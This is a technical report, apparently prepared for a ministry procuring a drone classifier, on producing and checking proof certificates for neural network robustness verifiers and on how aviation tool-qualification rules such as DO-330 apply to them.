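A certificate already includes the slopes α that a fast verifier tunes, and splits add another set of weights. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that fixing a neuron's phase may not by itself tighten the bounds, because bound propagation treats each neuron separately and does not carry that condition to the rest of the network. β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN uses, therefore adds the condition to the calculation with a non-negative multiplier β and tunes β together with α.

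In the small network with two hidden neurons, take the case x ≥ 0, where the margin is 0.6 − x + b. With α = 0.55, the lower line for b gives

m ≥ 0.05 + 0.1x.

Over the original range from −1 to 1, this limit falls to −0.05 at x = −1, which is outside this case. Since x is not negative here, the verifier may subtract βx from the right-hand side. Setting β = 0.1 gives m ≥ 0.05. The certificate for this case consists of the weights 0.55 on b ≥ 2x − 1, 0.45 on b ≥ 0 and 0.1 on x ≥ 0.

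The verifier normally throws these numbers away. Once the limit for a piece is positive, it drops the piece and uses the memory for the next batch. To leave a proof, it would have to save the following for every finished piece:

- the neurons it split on and the phase it gave each of them
- the slope α for every unstable neuron and the multiplier β for every split
- the limits l and u that define each neuron's triangle, with the weights that justify them.

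The limits take up the most space because each one comes from its own bound propagation through the earlier layers, with its own slopes. A network with 3,000 unstable neurons has 6,000 limits. If each depends on 1,500 slopes on average, justifying them takes nine million numbers, or 36 megabytes in 32-bit format. A verifier that computes the limits once and reuses them for every piece adds only about 12 kilobytes per piece, so a run with 40,000 pieces would produce a file of about half a gigabyte. If the verifier recomputed all the limits for every piece, the file would exceed a terabyte.

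Rounding errors during the search are a smaller obstacle, because a checker can recompute each bound from the saved α and β in safe arithmetic. But the checker has to repeat one bound propagation for every piece, and safe arithmetic is slower.

Other techniques are harder to record in a certificate. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and on smaller networks it uses a MILP solver. The certificate would have to prove that each cutting plane excludes no counterexample. It would also need evidence for the MILP solver's conclusions, and Gurobi does not supply that evidence.

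### Recording only the splits

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, avoided most of this bookkeeping by saving only the splits. When the verifier finishes a branch, it records which neurons it had set to active or inactive. They call this file an activation pattern tree proof (APTP). For the small network, the file would contain one case with neuron *a* inactive and one with it active. The file omits the network's weights because the checker reads them from the ONNX file.

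Many verifiers split on neurons, so the same proof format suits several of them. Duong and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The description of α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition report does not mention proofs, so the ministry should not assume that a vendor's copy can produce them.

An APTP file divides the checker's work into smaller cases but contains no evidence that any of them is impossible, so the checker has to establish this. It confirms that the tree covers both phases at every split, then uses Gurobi to search for a counterexample in each case. Some neurons in a case may still be unstable, and Gurobi then has to split further. The checker gave Gurobi problems with an average of 414 unstable neurons for α,β-CROWN's proofs and 601 for NeuralSAT's. In principle, a file with no splits would pass for any robust network if Gurobi had enough time. Acceptance of a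 file also depends on Gurobi's floating-point arithmetic.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* tests proof checking on 400 true robustness properties, 25 for each of 16 ReLU networks. Eight networks are fully connected, with up to 3,072 neurons and 1.7 million parameters, and eight are convolutional, with up to 3,920 neurons and 180,000 parameters. Verification and checking together had a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. With NeuralSAT as the verifier, 363 problems, or 91%, ended with a checked proof, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker. Only 14 of the 200 NeuralSAT problems on fully connected networks ended without a checked proof, so even the largest of these networks has at least 11 checked proofs.

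Most of that difference could come from the verifiers, since NeuralSAT is much faster than Marabou. To compare the checkers alone, Duong and colleagues extracted APTP files from 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with theirs. Part of the speedup may come from running in parallel, since their checker can work on several cases at once and the test machine had 64 processor cores.

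Two shortcuts increased the number of checked proofs by 46%. The checker computes which neurons cannot change phase and replaces their activation functions with linear ones. After ruling out a case, it also tries to rule out the larger case that the verifier split to create it. If Gurobi can rule that out too, the checker skips the rest of the branch. The checker accepted 93.7% to 99.4% of the proofs from each of two configurations of NeuralSAT and two of α,β-CROWN. It was more likely to run out of time on problems with many unstable neurons.

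### Writing out every step

*PICID*, by contrast, records each step in detail. Its verifier combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for Boolean formulas. CaDiCaL chooses the phases of the neurons, and Marabou tests whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. Together they produce a joint proof in Alethe, an existing format for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic. *PICID* tests the proofs with Carcara, an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic.

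Proofs also speed up PICID's search. Suppose CaDiCaL has fixed the phases of 20 neurons when Marabou finds a contradiction, but the proof uses only three of those phases. PICID then learns a rule that excludes every combination containing those three, so it never examines the rest of those combinations. On properties that hold, PICID was on average between 2.5 and 6 times as fast as the proof-producing version of Marabou, depending on the benchmark.

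PICID is still far slower than verifiers that don't produce proofs. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, PICID proved 267 properties with 16 processor cores and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties on safeNLP with a limit of 20 seconds. General-purpose solvers that produce proofs do even worse. Given two hours per problem, cvc5 solved none of the ACAS Xu problems.

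Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. On safeNLP, PICID took an average of 19 seconds to prove a property on a single core, and Carcara took 50 seconds to check the proof. When PICID divided the search among 16 cores, verification time fell to 9 seconds but checking time rose to 70. The developers suspect that the cores proved many of the same facts separately, and they plan to have the cores share results.

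The single-core version reported that 568 properties held. Carcara finished checking the proofs for 514 of them and accepted 510 (99.2%), slightly below the more than 99.9% that the developers give. For the other 54, either PICID settled the problem before the search started and so produced no proof, or the check exceeded its time or memory limit.

Three of the four unsuccessful proofs had *holes*, steps that PICID had marked as unproven because its numerical check failed. In a problem from cersyve, a benchmark of networks for control systems, PICID wrongly reported that a property held, but its proof had holes at the cases where the error could have occurred. A buyer who received only the verdict would have had no warning, but a checker that rejects incomplete proofs would have rejected the proof.

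### Making proofs shorter

Marabou also records many lemmas that its final proof does not need, because it saves each lemma about ReLU bounds as soon as it derives it, before it is clear which ones will matter. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes how to remove the unneeded lemmas. When Marabou finds a contradiction, it traces which bounds the weighted sum uses, then which earlier lemmas those bounds depend on, and so on back to the original problem. Once the search has left the part of the tree where a lemma applies, Marabou deletes the lemma if no proof there has used it.

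A further step removes lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. In the paper's example, a weighted sum that must equal zero is at most −2, which is a contradiction. Replacing one lemma's bound with the looser original bound raises the maximum to −1. This is still negative, so the contradiction remains and Marabou can drop the lemma. Marabou starts with the lemmas whose removal raises the maximum least, so that it can remove as many as possible.

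On ACAS Xu, this reduced the average proof from 302,021 weight vectors to 52,890. Each vector has one number for each of about 600 equations. In 64-bit format, a file that stores every zero would shrink from about 1.5 gigabytes to a quarter of a gigabyte. Checking became more than eight times as fast, but verification took 11% longer, on top of the 5.7% that Isac and colleagues measured for producing proofs.

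Using less memory also lets Marabou finish more problems. Without minimisation, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. When Marabou only traced unused lemmas, no queries ran out of memory, and it proved 107 properties instead of 82. Adding the further minimisation step made the proofs smaller but caused 11 memory failures and reduced the number of proved properties to 104, so the most thorough minimisation is not always best.

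Another way to shorten proofs is to verify a smaller network. For example, if two neurons, ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(x + 0.2), both add to a rival class's score, replacing them with 2 × ReLU(x + 0.2) never lowers that score. If the correct class still wins in the simplified network, it must also win in the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the proof into two parts. An existing proof-producing verifier proves the property for the smaller network, and a new kind of proof shows that the result carries over to the original. The paper describes this work as preliminary. The method could help most with large networks, where proofs are long mainly because of the number of splits, but only if the simplified network is still robust.

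### Comparing the costs

The table gives average figures for each method. Their developers tested them on different machines and problems, so times from different papers are only roughly comparable. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method and benchmark | Neurons per network | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 vectors | 266 s | 66 s |
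| Marabou with minimisation, ACAS Xu | 300 | 52,890 vectors | 295 s | 8 s |
| Marabou, CORA | 1,750 | 49,202 vectors | 1,278 s | 1,633 s |
| Marabou with minimisation, CORA | 1,750 | 8,820 vectors | 1,583 s | 266 s |
| PICID, ACAS Xu | 300 | – | 256 s | 173 s |
| PICID, safeNLP | 128 | – | 19 s | 50 s |
| PICID, MNIST | 512 to 1,024 | – | 58 s | 9 s |
| NeuralSAT with APTP | 64 to 3,920 | 95 cases | – | – |
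| α,β-CROWN with APTP | 64 to 3,920 | 230 cases | – | – |

CORA here refers to a benchmark of image classifiers, named after the verifier from the same team. An APTP file has far fewer entries than a Marabou proof, but Gurobi must solve a whole problem for each entry, whereas checking a Marabou vector requires only a weighted sum.

The largest network with a checked proof depends on what counts as a proof. With APTP, it has 1.7 million parameters. Marabou produces detailed proofs for the CORA networks, which have about 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, but its own checker uses rounded arithmetic. PICID's proofs, which Carcara checks exactly, are for networks with at most 1,024 neurons and about 400,000 parameters.

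The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the largest network with an APTP proof. α,β-CROWN finished 56 points below the maximum over the 24 main-track benchmarks, each worth 100 points, so it must have solved some of the 18 VGGNet16 problems. Some of these problems let only one pixel vary, which makes them much easier than problems where all the pixels vary. The size gap would probably be smaller for the kind of robustness claim that the ministry is buying.

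### Whether competitions should require proofs

Ladner and colleagues, who organise VNN-COMP, describe requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal. This would expose false verdicts that no competitor can refute. For example, it could settle whether ACT really proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers. Duong and colleagues consider unsound results unacceptable and think their format lets existing verifiers supply evidence without being rebuilt.

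Requiring proofs immediately would exclude many networks. PICID and the APTP checker support only ReLU networks, and the APTP checker does not yet support residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. About a third of the main-track benchmarks include functions such as sigmoid or softmax. Verifiers would also have to record techniques such as cutting planes in their proofs or stop using them. If the organisers counted only proved verdicts, the competition would measure progress on a much narrower set of problems.

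Large files are a weaker objection. Solvers for Boolean formulas have produced proofs far larger than those in the table, including a 200-terabyte proof in 2016 for a problem about Pythagorean triples. The annual SAT competition for these solvers first ran separate tracks for those that produce proofs, and later made proofs compulsory in its main track. In recent years it has allowed 5,000 seconds to solve a formula and 40,000 seconds to check the proof. Checking can also be fast. *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, a 2023 paper by CaDiCaL developers Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, reports checking proofs in less time than the solver took to produce them. LRAT is a proof format that lists the earlier clauses each step needs.

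Proofs are easier to record for Boolean formulas because the clauses a solver learns during its search already form most of the proof. Neural network verifiers also have to justify arithmetic, and their developers have not agreed on a proof format. Marabou has its own format, PICID uses Alethe, APTP resembles VNN-LIB, and Gokavarapu has specified another. The formats also contain different amounts of evidence, so converting APTP files to Alethe would require working out the missing steps.

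SV-COMP, the software verification competition, accepts less complete evidence. A verifier that declares a program correct submits a *witness*, which usually contains conditions that hold whenever the program reaches certain points. Separate tools called validators use it to rebuild the proof. In most categories, the verifier gets full points only if a validator succeeds. An APTP file similarly guides a second solver, which still has substantial work to do. VNN-COMP could adopt such a rule sooner than a requirement for detailed proofs, but false verdicts could go undetected if the verifier and the validator shared a weakness such as Gurobi's rounding.

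Tools in the confluence competition decide whether a set of rewriting rules always leads to the same final result, whatever order a program applies them in. The competition has both ordinary categories and certified ones, in which tools write proofs in a common format and a checker called CeTA must accept them. A certified category in VNN-COMP would let developers compete on proofs for ReLU networks now without excluding vision transformers from the main ranking. The ministry could also see how much performance each verifier loses when it has to prove its answers.

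A vendor has less reason than a competition entrant to object to slower verification. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests using fast verification while a network is still changing, then switching to a strategy that makes proofs easier to check once all the properties hold. The vendor then needs to produce and check proofs only once per delivered network. If each of the 500 images took the full 1,000 seconds allowed in that paper's tests, verification and checking would take less than six days on one machine.

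## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A bug in the verifier cannot make a correct checker accept a false claim, but a bug in the checker can. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it says. The verifier, its developers and the vendor's computers are outside it, because a correct checker rejects any proof they got wrong. For a certificate like Marabou's, the trusted base includes:

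- the checker's code, which might, for example, forget to look for the second branch of a split
- the arithmetic library, which adds and multiplies the long whole numbers in exact fractions
- the compiler, which turns the checker into machine instructions and can mistranslate it
- the theorem prover, if someone used one to prove the checker correct, and any facts they told it to assume
- the parsers, which read the network file and the property file
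- the meaning that the checker gives to each network operation, such as average pooling.

The ministry also has to trust the computer that runs the checker, but it can guard against a faulty machine by repeating the check on another one. An expert can read a small checker line by line but may overlook mistakes, so researchers have also tried to prove such programs correct.

### The Imandra checker

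Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that rounds its sums, and nobody has proved its code correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a theorem prover that is also a programming language based on part of OCaml. A theorem proved in Imandra is about the program that runs. Researchers often prove a theorem about a mathematical model instead and then write the real program separately, which can introduce new mistakes.

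The theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, the query has no solution. A query here consists of a matrix of equations, a lower and an upper bound for every variable, and a list of ReLUs. The proof works upwards from the leaves:

1. At a leaf, the weighted sum rules out any solution by the easy half of Farkas' lemma. The proof of this half in Imandra takes nearly 200 lines with its supporting lemmas.
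2. At a split, every solution of the parent's constraints also satisfies the constraints of at least one branch. For a ReLU, either the input is negative and the output is zero, or the input is at least zero and the output equals it.
3. If neither branch has a solution, the parent has none either. Repeating this step up to the root proves the theorem.

The article contains a slip of the kind the second step rules out. Its printed lemma about ReLU splits requires the neuron's input to be at most zero in the active branch, instead of at least zero. A checker programmed that way would ignore every case where the input is positive, and could accept a false proof. The Imandra code uses the correct bound.

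In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) described an earlier, less complete version. They had proved the step for leaves and some facts about splits, but not that the splits, as programmed, cover every case, which the later theorem proves.

Marabou's certificates normally include lemmas about ReLU bounds, which help it handle larger networks. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but nobody has yet proved that it does so soundly, so the theorem covers only certificates without them. The theorem also takes the matrix of equations as given. If the program that builds this matrix translates the ONNX file incorrectly, the checker can correctly accept a proof about the wrong network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to cover this translation.

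The checker is also slow, taking about 8,000 times as long as Marabou's C++ checker on proofs for one of the two test networks and about 900 times as long on the other. These figures exclude all proofs of 5 megabytes or more. By the earlier estimate, an average ACAS Xu proof is about 50 times that size even after minimisation.

### A certifier that needs no certificates

If the program that decides robustness is simple enough, someone can prove it correct once, and its results then need no separate certificates. This is hardly feasible for a program as large as Marabou, since proving code correct takes roughly ten times as much work as writing it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) therefore chose a much simpler method based on Lipschitz constants. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language in which programmers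 state what each procedure must do and an automatic prover checks whether the code does it.

The certifier that Murray later attacked compares the margin with Lε. It computes L by multiplying together the maximum factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. For the last layer, it uses the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. ReLUs don't increase L, because they never move two values further apart.

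In the small network with two hidden neurons, the hidden weights are 1 and 2, so the first layer stretches its input by a factor of √5. The difference between the two output rows has length √2, which gives L = √10 ≈ 3.16. The margin at x = 0 is 0.6, so this method certifies a radius of only about 0.19, although branch and bound proved robustness for a radius of 1. To get useful results, a vendor has to train the network to keep these factors small.

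Calculating the stretch factors is the hardest part to get right. The usual *power method* repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a true factor of 2. Starting from (1, 1), the power method gives estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. These are all too low, which makes the certified radius too large.

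Tobler and colleagues instead used *Gram iteration*, which approaches the factor from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM n times and takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For the same matrix, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 as n increases. Because exact fractions would grow very long, the program cuts the entries to 16 decimal places after each step and adds an allowance proven to cover the error.

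Dafny confirmed that whenever the certifier accepts an output, no input within distance ε changes the class, provided that the network computes exactly.

Tobler and colleagues based their design on an unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues, in which they found two programming errors. To avoid dividing by zero, Leino's program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights were very small, this addition made the estimated stretch factor much too low. An attacker could trigger the error without meaningfully changing the network, by repeatedly halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's. After Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary MNIST classifier, Leino's program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

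The other error made the program certify an input as robust at any radius if all classes had the same score. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, so it is not robust at all. Attackers who know the weights can search for one by gradient descent. Leino's program also had a rounding problem that could make L zero for networks with tiny weights.

### What the verified certifier costs

The verified certifier gives nearly the same results as Leino's program on networks trained for this method. On MNIST, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, and Leino's program certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust. Computing L took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, 20 minutes for the Fashion MNIST network, and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

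The larger limitation is that the program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its CIFAR-10 network classified 57.7% of the test images correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 35.95%. The best unverified result at the same radius, with a more advanced network, was 78.1%. According to Tobler and colleagues, adding biases should be easy, and convolutional layers may also be possible.

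Anyone who relies on the certifier has to trust Dafny, its compiler and Z3, the logic solver Dafny uses. They also have to trust some textbook facts that the researchers told Dafny to assume, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that a matrix never stretches a vector by a factor greater than the matrix's Frobenius norm. These facts are well established, but a mistake in writing one down could let Dafny accept a proof of something false.

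The assumption that the network computes without rounding is more serious, because Murray showed with counterexamples that rounding in the deployed network can invalidate this certifier's results. Murray proved the theory behind a repaired method in Rocq, assuming only standard facts about stretch factors, but the repaired certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has proved correct. The ministry therefore has to choose between a verified program that ignores the network's rounding and an unverified one that accounts for it.

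### Proofs for bounding rules

Verifiers based on bound propagation contain far too much code to prove correct in full, but the rules they use to bound each layer are short. *ConstraintFlow* reports that its language expresses a whole analysis in tens of lines, while existing libraries need thousands. A prover can then check the rules separately from the rest of the code.

ProveSound, the procedure described in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, takes one rule at a time. It assumes that the bounds on the neurons entering a layer are correct and asks Z3 whether the output could ever fall outside the new bounds. For the upper side of the ReLU triangle, the question is whether any values with l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u satisfy

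ReLU(z) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

No counterexample exists, so the rule is sound. If a programmer writes z + l instead of z − l, the values l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1 give a counterexample, because the faulty line gives 0 and the ReLU gives 1.

If every rule turns correct bounds into correct bounds, the final bounds are correct however many layers the network has. But ProveSound limits the number of neurons per layer. With a limit of 2,048, it took about 15 minutes to prove DeepPoly's rule for weighted sums, while the rule for ReLU took 1.5 seconds. Its developers tested limits of up to 8,192 neurons, which is enough for a CIFAR-10 image but far too few for an ImageNet image. They left out sigmoid and tanh because including them could make the problems given to Z3 undecidable.

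A proved rule still has to become a program that runs on a real network. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, present Neuton, which does this translation automatically. The rules describe single neurons, but fast programs work on whole layers as *tensors*, or arrays of numbers. This makes some mistakes easy to miss. For example, a program can multiply the list (1, 2) into a two-by-two table of ones either along the rows or down the columns:

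- Along the rows, the result is (1, 2) in both rows.
- Down the columns, the result is (1, 1) in the first row and (2, 2) in the second.

Both versions run without an error message, but only one matches the rule. Neuton works out which version the rule requires, and Singh and colleagues prove that their translation preserves the rule's meaning. They used Neuton to run eight analyses on 32 networks, at speeds competitive with hand-written libraries where these existed.

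ProveSound reasons about real numbers, so a proved rule can still produce a wrong bound when the translated program rounds.

### What each approach leaves to trust

The three approaches prove different things, so the ministry has to trust different software for each. With all three, it also has to trust the parsers and the meaning given to each network operation.

| | Imandra checker | Dafny certifier | ProveSound with Neuton |
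|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Acceptance of a certificate without lemmas | Every output that the certifier accepts | Each bounding rule |
| What else must be correct | Imandra; the program that builds the matrix | Dafny and Z3; the assumed facts | ProveSound and Z3; Neuton and its tensor library; the code that produces the verdict |
| Does the program round? | No | Only with a proven allowance | Yes |
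| Largest size shown | 137 ReLUs | 1,664 hidden neurons | Rules for up to 8,192 neurons per layer |
| Time | About 25 seconds per proof | Up to 19 hours per network, then 8 milliseconds per output | No separate check per result |

None of the three proofs covers rounding in the deployed network. For small ReLU networks from an untrusted vendor, the Imandra checker gives the ministry the strongest evidence, and it does not require a particular training method. The Dafny certifier can handle larger networks and needs no proof from the vendor, but it is useful only if the ministry can require a suitable design and training method when it orders the network.

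Proofs for bounding rules scale best, but they mainly help the people who develop verifiers. They do not show that the vendor ran the proved rules on the delivered network. To confirm that, the ministry would itself have to rerun the verifier.

### Reading the network and the property

If the verifier misreads the property file and the checker reads it correctly, the checker will normally reject the proof. If the checker misreads the file, it may accept a valid proof of the wrong property. Suppose the file describes a counterexample as an image for which "truck" or "tree" scores at least as high as "tank". If the checker reads "or" as "and", the proof only has to show that "truck" and "tree" never both score at least as high as "tank" on the same image. A network that mistakes tanks for trucks could then pass.

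Such differences were a risk with VNN-LIB 1.0. It was a subset of SMT-LIB, an established language for logic solvers, and was simple enough that files were easy to read. But Ladner and colleagues report that it had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. VNN-LIB 1.0 also could not describe properties that involve several networks or apply one network more than once.

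Matthew Daggitt, one of the researchers who had criticised the lack of a defined meaning, asked for comments on version 2.0 of the standard in July 2025 and announced its release on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, on 14 December. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar that determines which files are valid, and typing rules that let a parser reject expressions that combine incompatible kinds of values. The standard comes with parsers for several languages, including C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Shared parsers should reduce disagreements between tools, but a bug in one could affect every tool that uses it, as the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA did.

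Not all tools fully support version 2.0 yet. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, but tools fell back to the old format when a file contained something they didn't recognise. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027. The ministry's checker should reject any file it cannot fully interpret, because guessing what the file means would be unsafe.

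Checking a file against a grammar also does not show that the file describes the property the ministry wants. If the vendor writes the radius 2/255 as 0.00784, the proof covers slightly less than the claimed radius. If the lower limit for one pixel is higher than its upper limit, the set of allowed inputs is empty, so every property holds and even a perfect checker will accept the proof.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also doesn't define what the operations in the ONNX file mean. If the checker treats every pooling window as moving by its own width, it may accept a proof about a network that the drone doesn't run. The ministry can test for such mistakes by running the checker's version of the network on ordinary images and comparing the scores with ONNX Runtime's. A difference much larger than rounding error would mean that either the checker or ONNX Runtime interprets the file incorrectly.

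### Proofs from untrusted authors

If a checker is sound, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, rely on this to let language models write bounding rules. One model proposes several rules, and a second model repairs any that are badly formed. ProveSound then tries to prove each rule. If all fail, the system measures how far each is from sound and returns the closest one to the first model with a counterexample. This repeats until a rule passes or the attempts run out.

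Gu and colleagues demonstrate the method on HardSigmoid, a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at −3 to 1 at 3 and is constant elsewhere. They chose it because they knew of no sound DeepPoly rule for it that the model could have memorised, but *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* had already reported a verified rule for it. ProveSound tests only whether a rule is sound. A rule that always bounds HardSigmoid between 0 and 1 would pass, although it is too loose to be much use. Gu and colleagues report that their generated rules were about as precise as hand-written ones for common functions.

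Vibecheck's developers also relied on AI, but the only evidence that their verifier is sound is its test results, whereas an AI-written rule that passes ProveSound has a proof. AI can also produce much longer proofs. In November 2026, the proof checker Lean accepted a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

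People still have to read the proof's assumptions and the theorems it is meant to establish. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally audited the definitions, the assumed facts and the main theorems. A prover cannot do this audit, because it will accept a correct proof even if the network is badly defined. If a vendor supplies a verified checker, the ministry should have its own expert read the same parts and then run the prover on the complete proof.

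## What aviation and defence rules ask of verification tools

Civil aviation has long had rules for how much evidence a tool needs before anyone may rely on its output. Producing this evidence is called *tool qualification*. According to *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that certification requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The evidence must give at least as much confidence as the step the tool replaces.

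An authority grants credit for a tool only within a particular project, so a vendor cannot buy a verifier that is qualified for every purpose. The user also has to test the tool on the machines where it will run and renew the qualification when those machines change. This requirement suits neural network verifiers, since α,β-CROWN gave different verdicts on a CPU and a GPU in Tsao and Talbot's tests.

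### How much evidence a verifier needs

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, ranks software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. Its companion, DO-330, sets out the evidence for tools at five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the software and on what a tool error could do:

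| What a tool error could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the tool's output also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A robustness verifier does not change the network, so it belongs in one of the last two rows. If the drone's classifier is Level B software, the verifier needs TQL-5 when the vendor uses its "holds" verdicts only to show robustness, and TQL-4 when the vendor also uses them to justify skipping some flight tests.

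The two levels differ mainly in whether the tool's internal design must be examined. At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do and shows with test cases that it does so. At TQL-4, the developer must also describe all the tool's functions, give details of its architecture and verify that the tool meets this description. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, notes that a user who cannot get these documents from a supplier can either produce the missing evidence or accept TQL-5 and claim credit only for what the tool checks directly.

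TQL-5 is a weak standard for a program as complicated as a neural network verifier. The user could qualify Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI assistant, without anyone reading its code. auto_LiRPA could also have qualified despite its pooling bug, because the bug affected only some pooling layers and test cases without such a layer would not have revealed it.

External components are another weak point. DO-330 uses this term for routines that a tool calls but that are not part of it, such as file-management routines. According to Pothon, only TQL-1 and TQL-2 require reviewers to confirm that the developer has identified these components and their interfaces correctly, and only TQL-1 requires tests to exercise each of their functions. If Gurobi counts as an external component, neither requirement applies to a verifier at TQL-4 or TQL-5, although solvers are a known source of false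 "holds" verdicts.

### Sound methods and unsound tools

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires tools that prove properties mathematically to use a sound method. Cofer gives peer-reviewed papers as the typical evidence and warns, "Not soundness of the tool!" The committee left errors in the tool to the qualification process.

This requirement would exclude SobolBox, which returns "holds" when its search finds no counterexample. It would still allow the faulty versions of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, because their published methods were sound and the errors were in the code. A paper's proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so it may not cover rounding in either the verifier or the drone.

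Cofer, who worked for the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, argues that researchers think the rules require more of verification tools than they do. He warns that requiring more would discourage engineers from using formal methods. His concern is reasonable when the alternative is a manual review that misses more errors than the tool does. It is weaker for robustness, because no reviewer ever examined all the altered versions of an image. The nearest existing step is an attack that searches for counterexamples, and a verifier must provide more confidence than an attack does to support a claim of proof.

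### Checking the output instead of the tool

A tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that another tool may do this checking, but that tool then needs qualification. A vendor could therefore use an unqualified verifier to produce proof certificates and qualify only the checker. The checker could miss an error but not insert one, so it would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the vendor also used the checker's results to justify skipping other work at Level A or B.

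The checker and the verifier must not share a weakness. DO-330's supporting material suggests having separate people develop the checker, or giving it a different technical approach. Pothon adds that tools do not count as dissimilar if they share code components, such as libraries. By that standard, the ministry should object if a verifier and the checker for its activation pattern tree proofs both use Gurobi. An exact checker like the one in Imandra avoids the problem because it does only simple arithmetic on weights the verifier already found.

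A developer can also claim credit only for what the check covers. Pothon's main example is a program that generates source code, with a second tool to check the result. Even if the code passes, its floating-point arithmetic, running time and memory use need separate work. Likewise, a certificate for the real-number model does not cover rounding on the drone.

Running a second verifier is a poor substitute for a checker. Pothon argues that unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used, though he notes that authorities have sometimes accepted two for simple jobs such as comparing files. For Level A and B software, he suggests that two sufficiently different verifiers qualified at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not be different enough, because both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA.

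These are Pothon's own views. An aviation software forum discussed the question but could not agree, and authorities may answer it differently. A vendor who plans to rely on two tools should get the authority's agreement first.

### A trial with proof certificates

NASA funded a trial of the checker approach, though not with neural networks. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the study, which Rockwell Collins led from 2014 to 2016 with encouragement from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification before. The team simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a *model checker*, which tries to prove that a system can never reach a bad state. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) also investigated whether a developer could qualify a proof checker instead of Kind 2.

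Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, describe how the certificates work. One of their examples is a small program whose output c starts at 1. At every step, c becomes the larger of its previous value and the sum of two inputs. The program should never output a negative number or zero while both inputs are positive. A certificate can consist of the statement c > 0, together with evidence for three facts:

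- The statement is true at the start, because c is 1.
- If it is true before a step, it is true afterwards, because c never decreases.
- It implies the required property.

Real systems need much longer statements, and Kind 2 may need to look back over several steps instead of one. The logic solver CVC4 then proves the three facts and writes its own proofs, which a small independent program checks. The ministry would not have to trust Kind 2's search or CVC4's.

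Mebsout and Tinelli also considered proving the model checker itself correct, but rejected this because the effort is enormous and developers have to redo proofs whenever they change the program. Certificates need far less human work, but they add computing time to every result. Mebsout and Tinelli consider a slowdown of up to about ten times reasonable. The Imandra checker would meet that limit on the small networks in its test.

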